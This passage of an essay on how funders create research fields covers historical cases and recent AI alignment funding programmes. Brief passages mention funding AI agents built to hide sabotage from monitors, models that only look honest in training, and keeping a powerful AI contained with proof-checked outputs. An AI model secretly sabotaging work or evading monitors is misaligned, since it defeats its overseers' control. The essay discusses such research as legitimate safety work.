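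Funders also compete with AI companies for researchers. Suppose ten researchers could each earn $1 million a year at a company and $200,000 at a university. Matching the company salaries would cost an extra $8 million a year, twice the budget in the example above. Most funders can't afford that, so they depend on people who want independence or who care enough about the problem to take less.

The companies also attract researchers by offering computing power, but this matters much less to theorists, so a funder with a small budget can compete for them more easily.

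## Research fields that funders set out to create

Researchers who take a grant for work on a topic the funder chose tend to return to their old topics when the money ends. They have more reason to stay if the new topic has a research community whose members build on each other's work, train newcomers, and share problems, standards and meeting places. Foundations have tried to create such communities since at least the 1930s, and some of the best-known attempts cost surprisingly little.

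### What a community needs

A research community needs:

- shared problems that its members agree are open and worth solving
- a way to judge results, such as proof, replication or a common test
- training, so that a student can learn the subject from someone who knows it
- meeting places where people hear about unfinished work
- journals or conferences that will publish the results
- jobs for people who specialise in the subject.

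A foundation that pays 16 complexity theorists to study AI debate has funded 16 projects, but the theorists may not yet be a research community. They start to become one when they use each other's lemmas, argue about which theorem to try next and send students to each other's groups.

Talented people working near each other don't always form a research field. In the 1950s and 1960s the University of Michigan had four research programmes that combined economics and psychology, but they "largely went their own ways", according to the historian Floris Heukelom (quoted in Svorenčík and Truc, 2022, *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications*). Herbert Simon won a Nobel prize in 1978 after decades of work on how people make decisions with limited information and time, but he never built a stable community of economists around it.

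A research community differs from a campaign, which exists to persuade people of something its members already believe, because researchers have to be free to find that the belief is wrong. Theorists funded to work on AI debate would be part of a campaign if they couldn't publish a proof that debate fails, or if they expected to lose their funding for publishing one.

### Molecular biology

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 to run its natural sciences division. The foundation had spent more than a decade supporting physics and chemistry, and Weaver thought those sciences now had tools that could answer open questions in biology. The Rockefeller Archive Center says he taught himself enough of the science to talk to researchers, then used the foundation's contacts in Europe and America to find people whose work crossed disciplines. According to the Philanthropy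 Roundtable, he visited laboratories and used fellowships and grants to persuade skilled experimenters to take up biological problems.

The new programme started in 1933, and the division paid for it by cutting support for other sciences. The California Institute of Technology and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala received major grants. Much of the remaining money went to smaller, targeted grants, which suited a foundation short of money in the Depression. Recruits included Linus Pauling, who studied chemical bonds, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who studied how genes govern metabolism. The historian Lily Kay estimated that the programme spent about $25 million in the United States between 1932 and 1959.

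Weaver called the subject "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and in 1938 "molecular biology". The name caught on quickly. In the mid-1940s, however, scientists moving into the field from physics and biochemistry still considered it a career gamble, according to *A report on scientific branch creation*. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, 20 years after the programme began and two years after it ended.

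By the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale, so Weaver moved the foundation's attention to agriculture. The timing was lucky because, as *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?* recounts, federal agencies replaced the big foundations after 1945 as the main supporters of basic research in America. The field's survival is therefore little evidence of what happens when a founding funder leaves and no richer one takes over.

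The foundation prepared more deliberately for its exit from a later programme on rice. When that programme started in 1984, nobody had a DNA map of rice or knew whether new genes could be put into the plant. The foundation persuaded some reluctant but well-qualified laboratories to try, and they had a map by 1988 and the first genetically altered rice by 1990. It then paid for fellowships, a journal and staff in Asia, and approached national agencies that might take over the funding. More than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part by the time the programme closed in 2000. Work continued through an Asian research network and through national programmes in China, India, Thailand and the Philippines.

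### Cognitive science

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began funding cognitive science much later in the field's life. Cognitive science tries to explain thinking by combining psychology, computer science, linguistics and several other disciplines. Many accounts date its birth to a symposium at MIT in September 1956, where Noam Chomsky spoke about grammar, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented an early AI program. According to Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes*, the field had a name by 1975.

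The Sloan Foundation began its cognitive science programme in the late 1970s. It had just finished a programme in neuroscience, and its officers wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind. Howard Gardner's history of the field, *The Mind's New Science*, puts the eventual commitment at $20 million. Sloan began with small grants to many institutions, which let it see who could use the money before it committed most of it in large grants to a few universities.

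In 1978 a committee of researchers tried to define cognitive science for the Sloan Foundation, and readers from the various disciplines objected to the result. Sloan's money still helped the field gain centres and conferences, which *Cognitive science* lists among the things that gave it an institutional presence. After Sloan's programme ended, the field kept its journal, its society and some university departments. But psychologists came to dominate the journal, and the disciplines never merged as closely as the founders had hoped.

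An earlier attempt had relied mainly on meetings. From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Foundation paid for a series of conferences on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. The mathematicians, engineers and social scientists who attended developed a common vocabulary, and their ideas spread into many other subjects. But cybernetics didn't last as a unified movement. After each conference, the participants returned to separate departments that had their own standards and jobs.

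### Behavioural economics

Eric Wanner, a psychologist who had edited a series of books on cognitive science, joined the Sloan Foundation in 1982. He hoped to bring economists and psychologists together to study how people actually make economic decisions. He asked Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two psychologists who had found systematic errors in human judgement, how a foundation could help. Kahneman replied that it wasn't a project on which it was "possible to spend a lot of money honestly". He said the foundation should support economists who were willing to be influenced by psychology, because there was no use in paying psychologists who wanted to influence economics.

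Wanner took the advice. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, an early grant let the economist Richard Thaler spend 1983–84 with Kahneman in Vancouver, and Thaler says behavioural economics "really crystallized" in his mind during that time. Sloan's formal programme began in 1984. Sloan originally meant to support Simon's approach as well as Kahneman and Tversky's, but Kahneman and Tversky's was dominant by 1985. Wanner became president of Russell Sage in 1986, and that foundation joined the programme.

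The economists didn't welcome the new work. According to Wanner, finance specialists at a 1986 conference in Chicago tried to ridicule it out of existence. Thaler and his colleagues responded by publishing in the leading economics journals rather than specialist ones. From 1987 Thaler also wrote a regular column in a widely read journal about behaviour that standard theory couldn't explain. The group offered alternative models too, because they believed oddities alone wouldn't change many economists' minds.

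Sloan stopped paying in 1989, and Russell Sage closed the programme in its original form in 1992. Before it closed, Wanner asked the participants what they thought the programme had achieved and what should come next. The foundation then gave a much smaller annual sum to a group of leading researchers, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, and let them choose how to apply their work to social problems. In 1994 it started a two-week summer camp for about 30 advanced students and junior academics. David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, who became leading figures in the field, both attended.

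Russell Sage spent $8.3 million on behavioural economics between 1986 and about 2011, or roughly $330,000 a year. This total excludes Sloan's spending and might be twice as large in today's money, but it is still small for the field it supported. For comparison, the joint call for research on multi-agent safety offered up to $10 million.

Behavioral economics spread well beyond the grantees. American authors without European co-authors wrote about 75% of its articles in the 1980s, but only 30% by the end of the 2010s. Kahneman won a Nobel prize in 2002 and Thaler in 2017. A funder should judge a research community by the quality of its answers as well as its size, because a flourishing community can still be wrong about important things. The field's best-known policy tool is the nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented. Svorenčík and Truc cite a 2022 analysis that, after adjusting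 for publication bias, found no evidence that nudges work.

### Neural networks

Neural networks are the basis of today's AI systems, but in 2004 most machine learning researchers preferred other methods. That year the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, with Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto as director. The institute brings together scientists from different universities for years at a time, and the members of this programme included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Yann LeCun in New York and several neuroscientists.

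The institute saw a gap quite different from Weaver's. These researchers already believed in neural networks and knew how to work on them, but they were isolated and struggled to attract students and get papers accepted in a subject most of their colleagues had given up on. A budget of a few hundred thousand dollars a year was enough for regular workshops, visits and summer schools. Most of the money for the research itself came from elsewhere.

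In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers by preparing one layer at a time. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies rushed into the field. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun later that year. The Canadian programme continued under Bengio and LeCun as Learning in Machines and Brains. Because the programme never closed, we can't tell whether the community would have survived without it, and after 2012 industry was paying for far more of the research.

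This is the most encouraging case for someone funding an unpopular alignment problem, because it suggests that a few capable people who believe in the problem may need only a little money and regular contact. It also shows that if they succeed, companies may hire the people who built the field just when it has the most students to teach.

### The ARPA model

The US Defense Department's research agency, founded in 1958 as ARPA and now called DARPA, gives individual programme managers much more control. Each manager joins for a fixed term, usually three to five years. The manager picks a problem, persuades the agency's director that it is worth attacking, and chooses teams to work on different parts of it. Outside reviewers may give advice, but the manager can overrule them. Once work begins, the manager checks progress against milestones and can change a project's direction, move its money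 or stop it.

An ARPA-style manager who wanted a monitor that could catch AI agents secretly sabotaging software might fund one team to build agents that try to hide sabotage, three to build monitors, and a fifth to test every monitor against every agent. After a year, the manager could stop the weakest monitor project and give its budget to the team that had found the best attack. An ordinary grant programme would probably let all five teams finish what they had proposed.

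Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argued in 2019 that the ARPA model suits only some kinds of research. The research needs a practical mission, so that a manager can tell progress from mere activity. The technology should be immature enough to improve quickly, and some failure in the existing system should be leaving good ideas unexplored. The agency also has to be able to hire expert managers quickly and give them real authority. It helps if someone is waiting to use the result, as the armed forces often are with DARPA's work.

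Monitors for AI agents meet most of these conditions. Alignment theory is a worse fit, since nobody can say how close an unfinished proof is to completion, and a manager who stops a project after two years without visible progress might stop the best one. Fixed terms at ARPA bring in new ideas and make managers hurry, but they can also make it harder to sustain a research community, because a new manager may have no interest in the predecessor's problem. By contrast, Weaver and Wanner each stayed for well over a decade, and Hinton ran the Canadian programme for about ten years.

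ARPA built lasting communities when it funded more than individual projects. From 1962, its computing office, first led by the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, supported large research groups at universities including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. These groups trained many of the people who later built American computer science. The agency, now called DARPA, has also used shared evaluations and vehicle races to get separate teams working on the same task.

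### Fields that grew slowly

Muehlhauser (2017) read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories for *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* to learn what Open Philanthropy could do for the young field of AI safety. He found that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. The failures he describes are just as useful, though he stresses that his accounts of them rest on quick reading.

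Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom. Both fields grew very slowly over several decades. Advocates of both wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the scientists in the nearest established fields. Those scientists resented the attention and pushed back. By one cryonicist's account, a society of cryobiologists changed its bylaws to keep cryonicists out. When the US government set up a national nanotechnology programme, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had created the field.

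Muehlhauser isn't sure that these disputes mattered, because both ideas may be too hard to carry out. But the hostility was still harmful and avoidable. Alignment researchers need people from machine learning and complexity theory, and few will join if they are told that their current work is worthless.

Another failure is easier to interpret because similar funders also had a success to compare it with. In the 1970s, American conservatives funded public-interest law firms. The firms were organised by region and stayed close to local businessmen, who dropped their conservative principles whenever state intervention suited their companies. Meanwhile, Henry Manne, a law professor, ran multi-week seminars that taught economics to other law professors and later to judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. He also started a scheme that paid economics students to take law degrees,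 and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic jobs.

In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a blunt report for one of the conservative foundations. He advised funders to depend less on business, compete for ideas in universities and stop paying for activities that were easy to count but achieved little. Several foundations took his advice and withdrew money from the work he criticised. A second generation of law firms, organised around issues, did much better in the Supreme Court.

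### Whether the fields would have grown anyway

Famous successes are a biased sample. If funders tried to start 40 fields, held workshops for all of them, and four flourished, historians would write about the four and find workshops every time. But the workshops would not explain why those four succeeded, since the other 36 had them too. Muehlhauser's sample has some of this bias because he favoured cases with good sources, and people write fewer books about fields that failed.

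Funders and grantees also write much of the history. Colin Camerer, an economist who took part in the Sloan and Russell Sage programme early in his career, called Russell Sage's spending, dollar for dollar, the best investment in social science any foundation had ever made. The foundation's web page quotes two conflicting accounts of who funded Thaler's year in Vancouver, one crediting Sloan and the other Russell Sage. Sloan is the more likely funder, because Wanner worked there at the time.

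Comparing similar fields gives better evidence than asking people in the fields that succeeded. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, grew quickly in America with $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other early funders in the late 1960s and 1970s. If that figure isn't adjusted for inflation, it is very roughly $100 million in today's dollars. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and many taught from a textbook written by early bioethicists.

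Bioethicists never gained as much influence in Europe as in the United States, although European doctors faced the same new technologies. The historian Robert Baker, whose account Muehlhauser finds compelling, says that European medical societies kept their authority over ethical questions, while the American Medical Association had given it up. If he is right, American funders succeeded partly because the association had left that role open, and the same money might have achieved much less in Europe.

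A group of behavioural economists that rivalled Thaler's founded its own society in 1982 and continued the older traditions of Simon and others. Its members published mostly in specialist journals, and mainstream economists largely ignored them. The society was inactive from 1988 to 1992. Wanner's money can't explain the whole difference between the groups, since Thaler's also kept more of the standard theory and arrived when economists were becoming more open to experiments. But the comparison suggests that a young field's choice of audience matters.

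Research on neural networks would probably have revived without the Canadian programme, though perhaps later. A Swiss group outside it was winning image-recognition contests with deep networks by 2011, and researchers inside and outside the programme benefited from faster chips and larger datasets. Historians have also argued since the early 1980s about how much credit the Rockefeller Foundation deserves for molecular biology.

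These funders can most plausibly claim to have made a field form sooner and influenced what it became. An earlier start can be very valuable. If a research community on some alignment problem would form by 2036 anyway, a funder who gets it started by 2031 has gained five years of work, possibly before AI systems become too capable to correct. The influence can also do harm. Sloan's choice of Kahneman and Tversky over Simon shaped behavioural economics for decades, and a funder who backs the wrong approach to alignment could attract good people to it for just as long.

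Neglected alignment problems may also lack backers who stand to profit, which some of these fields had. Muehlhauser thinks neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, may have risen mainly because its policies benefited rich people and big companies, who then paid to spread them. Computing companies likewise had strong reasons to take over neural network research. A funder who picks a problem because companies won't profit from it can't count on them to take over the funding.

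### Steps that recur

Some steps appear in most of the cases, while others answered a difficulty that only one or two of the fields had.

| Step | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Start with able people in or near the subject | All four main cases |
| Pay for visits, fellowships or meetings that cross disciplines | All four main cases |
| Keep one person in charge for about ten years or more | Molecular biology, behavioural economics, neural networks |
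| Run short courses for newcomers | Behavioural economics, neural networks, law and economics |
| Approach future funders before leaving | Rice research |
| Make small grants to many institutions, then large ones to a few | Cognitive science |
| Pay economists to learn from psychologists, and not the reverse | Behavioural economics |
| Get questions on the subject into licensing exams | Geriatrics |

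Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, was unusually expensive to establish. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants in the field worth $451 million, more than 50 times what Russell Sage spent on behavioural economics. Hartford needed to change how doctors, nurses and social workers across a country treated their patients, while Russell Sage needed a few dozen good economists to change what they studied. Most neglected alignment problems are closer to behavioural economics at first, although experiments on large models will cost far more than the economists' questionnaires did.

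The McDonnell and Pew foundations put up a middling budget of $12 million to start cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought (Pennisi, *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*). They planned to give 60% of the money to six institutions, $1.2 million each. Grants of that size let a university hire people and train students together, but they leave less for researchers elsewhere.

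A funder new to a neglected alignment problem can copy the cheap steps first. It could pay for a handful of researchers to spend a year with people from a neighbouring field, bring them together twice a year, and add a summer school once they have something to teach. The year of support and the meetings might cost $1 million to $2 million in all. Before paying for a centre, the funder could check whether the researchers had begun to use each other's results.

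## Communities that funders built within alignment research

Funders have tried two main ways of building communities in alignment research. They issue broad calls that invite people from many disciplines to propose whatever they think would help, or they run single-problem programmes that pay several groups to work on parts of one problem. Broad calls should be better at finding new people, but people who work on the same problem are more likely to use each other's results. In 2026 Coefficient Giving also began to award very large sums to single organisations.

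| Programme | Launched | Money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 | About $7m | 37 projects |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 2023 | $10m | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals and graduate students |
| The Alignment Project | 2025 | £27m | 60 projects |
| Joint call on multi-agent safety | 2026 | Up to $10m | Projects of up to $1m each |
| Safeguarded AI | 2024 | £59m | Teams building and applying tools for mathematical proof |
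| Resolution | 2026 | $160m, of which $52m is conditional | One organisation |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | 2026 | $10m to start | One organisation |

The table lists only inputs. Large numbers of applicants show that people will accept money for alignment research, but not that they will stay in the field. Better evidence of a research community would be grantees who keep publishing on the problem after their grants end, students who take it up, or new funders who pay for it after seeing results.

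### The 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won grants for up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Some wanted to build AI that learns what people prefer by watching them. Others planned to study the economic effects of AI or human control of autonomous weapons.

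Most of the grants were small. The largest was about $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), which leaves an average of roughly $150,000 for the other 36. Spread over three years, that is $50,000 a year, half the cost of a doctoral student in the earlier example. One of the smaller grants, of $49,310, went to the AI Impacts project. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected it to cover about a year of a part-time researcher's work.

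Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money and published a frank account of the process. It saw the call for proposals as the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety, so it wanted good applicants to feel that applying had been worth their time.

Musk's donation required the institute to spend $2 million in each of three years. One-year projects use money only in the first year, so funding them from his donation would have left some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy's contribution could pay for short projects instead, and many applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

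Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the call would have funded the extra projects without its money. It also thought some of the winners would probably have found funding elsewhere, but accepted this because it cared about the call as a whole and thought that rejecting talented people might discourage them from working on the subject.

The institute may have done more harm by telling finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, which made a fairly long application less worthwhile. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the funded projects included little work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), an unlucky gap in hindsight.

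Some of the grantees became central to alignment research. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper that got learning from human feedback to work with deep networks. Stuart Russell founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016, with Open Philanthropy as a major funder. Owain Evans won another grant in the institute's smaller 2018 round. But all three were interested in AI safety before the 2015 call, so the grants may have helped them without bringing them into the field.

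To measure the grants' effect, someone would have to compare the winners with the best rejected applicants. Outsiders can't do this because the rejected proposals are confidential. Open Philanthropy planned to publish updates on the projects, but it didn't expect to be able to say confidently how successful they were.

### Grants from a team that disappeared

In December 2023 OpenAI issued its own broad call, *Superalignment Fast Grants*. The company had set up a Superalignment team that year to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt funded the program, which offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised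 an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

The call offered newcomers generous terms, and its topics suited them. One was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor that makes mistakes. A university group can study this without frontier models by having a small model label the training data for a larger one, then checking whether the larger model copies the small model's errors or outperforms it.

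In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Grantees who received all their money still lost the people who had chosen the research directions and were most likely to use the results. The fellowship was also much shorter than a doctorate, so a student who took up weak-to-strong generalisation in 2024 would soon have needed other funding. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the grants, and the announcement included no measure of success.

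A company can reduce this risk by giving money to a fund that others run, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it contributed to the Alignment Project. But public funds can also lose their staff.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million to fund work on the agenda it had written for theorists and other specialists. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and private investment for start-ups, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Governments, companies and charities had contributed. Most of the additional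 backers joined before the fund had any research results, so their contributions show interest in alignment but don't yet show that the project has succeeded.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff checked each one for relevance, feasibility and originality, and shortlisted 101. They then worked with those applicants to improve their budgets, research plans and explanations of how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects in eight countries won funding.

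The mentoring is probably the best feature of the design. A physicist or an economist may have a powerful technique but only a vague idea of which alignment problem it could help with. A few conversations with a specialist can identify a suitable problem or show that the technique doesn't fit. The mentoring may even have drawn shortlisted applicants into alignment when they got no money, as the Swedish targeted calls seem to have done with their unsuccessful applicants. The institute could test this cheaply by checking what the 41 unfunded applicants publish over the next few years.

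In one project funded through a broad call, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many different settings of those numbers can do equally well on the training data, and nobody can reliably predict which one an optimiser will reach. This matters for alignment if one setting produces an honest model and another produces a model that only looks honest during training.

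An ordinary optimiser behaves roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which comes to rest in whatever valley it finds. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball never loses energy. It keeps moving, and a known probability distribution describes where it is likely to be. The Stanford project will test the method on larger models and examine whether researchers can use this predictability to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and toward more complex, aligned ones.

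Some of the money went to people already in the field, including a grant to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when few people know the subject, but a fund that wants to expand the field should report how many of its grantees are new to it.

The 60 grants average £450,000 (about $600,000), which is four times the typical grant in 2015 and enough for a small group to do serious work for a year or two. But the projects range across mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. If they covered 15 topics evenly, each topic would have four groups, and those groups might never meet. The fund has brought people into alignment research, but it is not known whether they now form one community, several or none. The grants are less than a year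 old, and nobody has evaluated them.

A second round would have helped, because it could have focused on topics where several groups had started well. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised to open one that summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute gave no reason, but it expected to offer other academic grants.

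Staff departures may be part of the explanation. In June, members of the alignment team that ran the project, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, launched a new research organisation. The timing doesn't prove a connection, since budgets or priorities might also have changed. But the project relied on staff who could mentor researchers from fields as different as physics and complexity theory, and they would be difficult to replace in a few months.

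The institute's other funding options are a poor substitute for researchers who had hoped to apply. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund for AI safety and security in general, with an emphasis on risks such as cyber-attacks and misuse. The fund gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project, normally pays monthly in arrears, and requires milestones. These terms might suit a team building a test, but they would be awkward for a mathematician who doesn't know in advance which lemma will be hardest.

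### Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI, which overlaps heavily with multi-agent safety, is the best example of a community built around one alignment problem. In December 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, published a research agenda on how AI systems could learn to cooperate with each other and with people. They divided the subject into understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments and designing institutions.

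Commitment illustrates why this is a separate problem from aligning a single system. Suppose two companies' AI agents negotiate a delivery contract. Both companies would gain from a deal, and each agent does exactly what its owner wants. But neither agent can prove that it will keep its promises, so they fail to agree. Making either agent more obedient to its owner wouldn't help, but a method that let one agent verify the other's commitments might.

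The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, followed in 2021 with a founding commitment of $15 million. It has paid for research, held events and helped to run contests. The 2023 and 2024 contests took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and required AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in shared environments.

The foundation is on its third round of doctoral fellowships. It defines its subject fairly strictly and generally won't consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person. It also gives low priority to work on agents that all share a goal, because it expects the worst failures when goals differ. Fellows can change their research topic and extend their support each year, as long as they stay within cooperative AI and the budget allows. This is a sensible way to keep a group together without forcing students to stick to an idea that has stopped working.

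The latest round is much less generous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers each fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or living stipend. If fully funding a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, the same money could support 13 fellows on these terms. The foundation still invites fellows to its events and gives them travel money to attend. The new terms suit students who already have a university salary and want colleagues in the field, but they are unlikely to persuade a student without funding to choose the subject.

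Fellowship applicants must also address neglectedness, which the foundation defines by how likely very similar work is to happen soon anyway. This definition is closer to additionality and more useful for assessing a single project.

In June 2026 the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org in a call for research on multi-agent safety. Google DeepMind lists four priorities:

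- realistic test environments, such as simulated markets
- the science of how groups of agents behave and fail
- systems for identity, reputation and commitment between agents
- ways to monitor groups of agents after release and limit the harm they do.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for larger projects, so the full $10 million would fund 10 projects at the higher limit or 33 at the lower one. The funders planned to choose the winners in autumn 2026.

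Schmidt Sciences applies the argument about company incentives when selecting individual grants. It says reviewers will ask whether there is a clear reason why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Google DeepMind is one of the funders and may know whether companies are already doing similar work, which could help reviewers check applicants' claims, since any applicant can write a plausible paragraph about market failure. Companies cannot lead projects under the call, but they can take part as partners.

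Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects through a series of one-year awards, and each new award depends on progress, so funding for later years isn't guaranteed. It makes an exception when a university needs several years of money in advance to hire a postdoctoral researcher. Otherwise, the recipient of a two-year project could offer only a one-year job, and it would be hard to persuade someone to change fields for that.

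The evidence of a community is stronger for cooperative AI than for the broad calls. Work from 2020 still guides researchers, the foundation is recruiting its third group of students, and larger funders have joined. Google DeepMind is only partly a new funder, however, because some of its researchers helped write the original agenda. The community also looks small, at 20 to 25 people by Arb's estimate. No independent study has separated the foundation's influence from the general growth of interest in AI agents.

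### Safeguarded AI

ARIA spent far more on a single problem, which it later changed. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad, with £59 million to pursue safety by design. It planned to keep a powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems, each with a mathematical guarantee.

For example, the contained AI might design a controller for an electricity grid and prove that, in a mathematical model of the grid, the controller would keep the voltage within safe limits. A small, trusted program would then check the proof. People would have to trust the checker, the model of the grid and the definition of safe, but not the powerful AI.

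The work had three parts. One set of teams would build mathematical languages and proof tools. Under ARIA's call for applicants, a single organisation would get £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. Other teams would try the method in areas such as energy and medical supply chains.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, and ARIA cancelled the award after a colleague asked why they didn't just stop.

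This was a good decision for funding neglected work. If AI companies were about to provide the same abilities anyway, most of the £18 million would have added nothing. The money went instead to the proof tools, which companies had less reason to build. ARIA could act quickly because, like the American ARPA, it gives programme directors unusual freedom. The decision hurt applicants who had spent weeks preparing a bid, some of whom may hesitate to apply to ARIA again.

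The programme's aim also changed. The plan had assumed that companies might keep the most dangerous AI models away from the public, making a secure facility the natural way to use them. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that assumption proved wrong. ARIA dropped its next call for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity, while existing projects continued to their planned end. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI* that an early international agreement to release powerful AI only through such checks now looks less likely.

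The programme now aims mainly to verify the software and other systems that AI produces. Teams are developing open-source tools that would let many AI agents write code together with proofs that it is correct. In an earlier American defence programme, skilled attackers failed to break a small operating system that had this kind of proof, even when it ran on a crewed helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand for larger systems takes enormous effort, and ARIA hopes AI can do most of the work.

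Correct software would make society safer in a world with capable AI, but it wouldn't show whether an AI system had the goals its developers intended. A funder who counts all £59 million as spending on safety by design will therefore overestimate how much work that subproblem gets.

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has stayed on as an adviser. The proof teams kept their contracts and objectives. The handover was much smoother than the one the Superalignment grantees had, and having a deputy who could take over cost ARIA very little.

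As of May 2026, ARIA had committed all its money for tools but still had some left for applications. It then invited teams to build and verify security-critical software, or to attack what other teams had built, which should at least make them study each other's work. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann expects the most important uses to come afterwards, from a growing group of researchers and companies, but says ARIA is still working out who will maintain the tools and how. It is too early to call the programme's teams a lasting community, because ARIA hasn't settled how the tools will be maintained and no independent evaluation is available.

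### The large bets of 2026

In June 2026, Irving and colleagues launched Sequent, an organisation later renamed Resolution. It brought together people from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that works on the mathematics of how neural networks learn. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, they started it because they thought alignment was "not on track", and planned to pursue several research directions that were short of resources.

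Coefficient Giving agreed to give Resolution $160 million after six weeks. Resolution will get a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The money is for mathematical theory and careful experiments that could give people more confidence in a method of alignment, or reveal obstacles that explain why alignment is hard.

The base grant alone would have paid for 180 projects at the Alignment Project's average of about $600,000. Researchers in a single organisation, though, can talk every day, share computing and drop a bad idea without applying for a new grant. Choosing and supervising 180 projects would also take a lot of staff time, which is Coefficient Giving's scarcest resource. But if Resolution's leaders misjudge which theories are promising, the mistake will affect far more money than a misjudged Alignment Project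 grant would.

The condition on the last $52 million protects Coefficient from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but not from funding a fully staffed organisation that discovers little. A condition covering that second risk would be hard to write, since nobody can specify in advance which theorems Resolution ought to prove.

Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, several times the number that Arb found working on the closest theoretical agendas in 2025. It will therefore have to recruit from other disciplines or take people from existing groups. It offers much higher pay than universities and most nonprofits, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. If it hires professors who have just won Alignment Project grants, their students may lose a supervisor.

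A small part of the base grant is for Resolution to pass on to outside researchers and shared community resources. This could partly make up for the people it hires away. Resolution will know which outside work is useful, but it will also be choosing among groups whose ideas compete with its own, so an outside reviewer or two would help.

Resolution has already used AI agents to turn a difficult piece of geometry, relevant to how neural networks learn, into a library of computer-checked proofs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that this took about a week and an estimated $135,000 in AI usage. The library is a useful shared tool, and it would be a good sign of a research community if other groups built on it. For now, Resolution depends on one funder, though it hopes to attract others.

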